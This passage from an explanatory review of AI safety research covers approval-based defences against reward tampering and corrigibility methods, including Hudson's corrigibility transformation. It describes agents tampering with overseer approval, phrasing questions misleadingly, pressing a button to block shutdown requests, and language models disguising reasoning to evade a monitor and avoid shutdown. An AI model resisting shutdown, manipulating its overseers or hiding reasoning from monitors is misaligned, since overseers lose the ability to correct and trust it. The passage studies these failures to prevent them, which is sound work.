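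In a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering, standard agents tampered, while agents using this method avoided it and still performed their tasks well. The approval scores were synthetic and accounted for long-term consequences, which human overseers may fail to foresee. The proof also assumes that tampering affects all answers equally. If tampering persuaded the overseer to add 10 only to the score for tampering, then at a 20% tampering rate, tampering would score 2 on average and work would score 1, so training would favour tampering.

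An agent that chooses its own questions cannot use the method unchanged. In the plagiarism case, it has to pick the book that exposes its essay, and a random draw from its policy may not include the book. Designers could let the agent choose the question but choose for themselves who answers it, and get the answer before the agent acts. The agent could still phrase the question misleadingly, so it would also need a correct model of how its phrasing affects the answer.

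### Accepting corrections without being uncertain

Some researchers try to make agents corrigible, meaning open to correction, without relying on uncertainty. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can make an ordinary reward-maximising agent meet all the usual criteria for corrigibility. It proposes separate objectives in a fixed order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after meeting the safety objectives.

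Hudson (2025) changes the agent's goal instead in *Corrigibility Transformation*. Suppose an agent earns 10 for reaching a target, but its path crosses a tile where it receives a shutdown request half the time. It can also take a detour, which reduces its reward by 1, to press a button that blocks these requests. Going straight to the target and accepting requests has an expected reward of 5, so the agent prefers the detour, which earns 9. Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests without losing reward, so going straight earns 10 and the detour has no benefit. For each action, the agent then receives the reward it would expect if it refused requests, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting requests earns 10.1, more than any other option. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and counts no later reward, so it loses nothing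 if it is then shut down.

Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance before a correction arrives. In grid experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted correction, but training on the transformed goal did not. Language models given the transformed goal in their prompts were much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. Prompting is a weaker test than training, because a model may not adopt a goal described in its prompt. The method also leaves one of Carey's problems unsolved. If avoiding the off switch earns even a small reward, the transformed agent will still avoid it, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the switch always lowers the agent's reward. The agent also gains nothing by reporting its doubts, so people have to discover its mistakes themselves.
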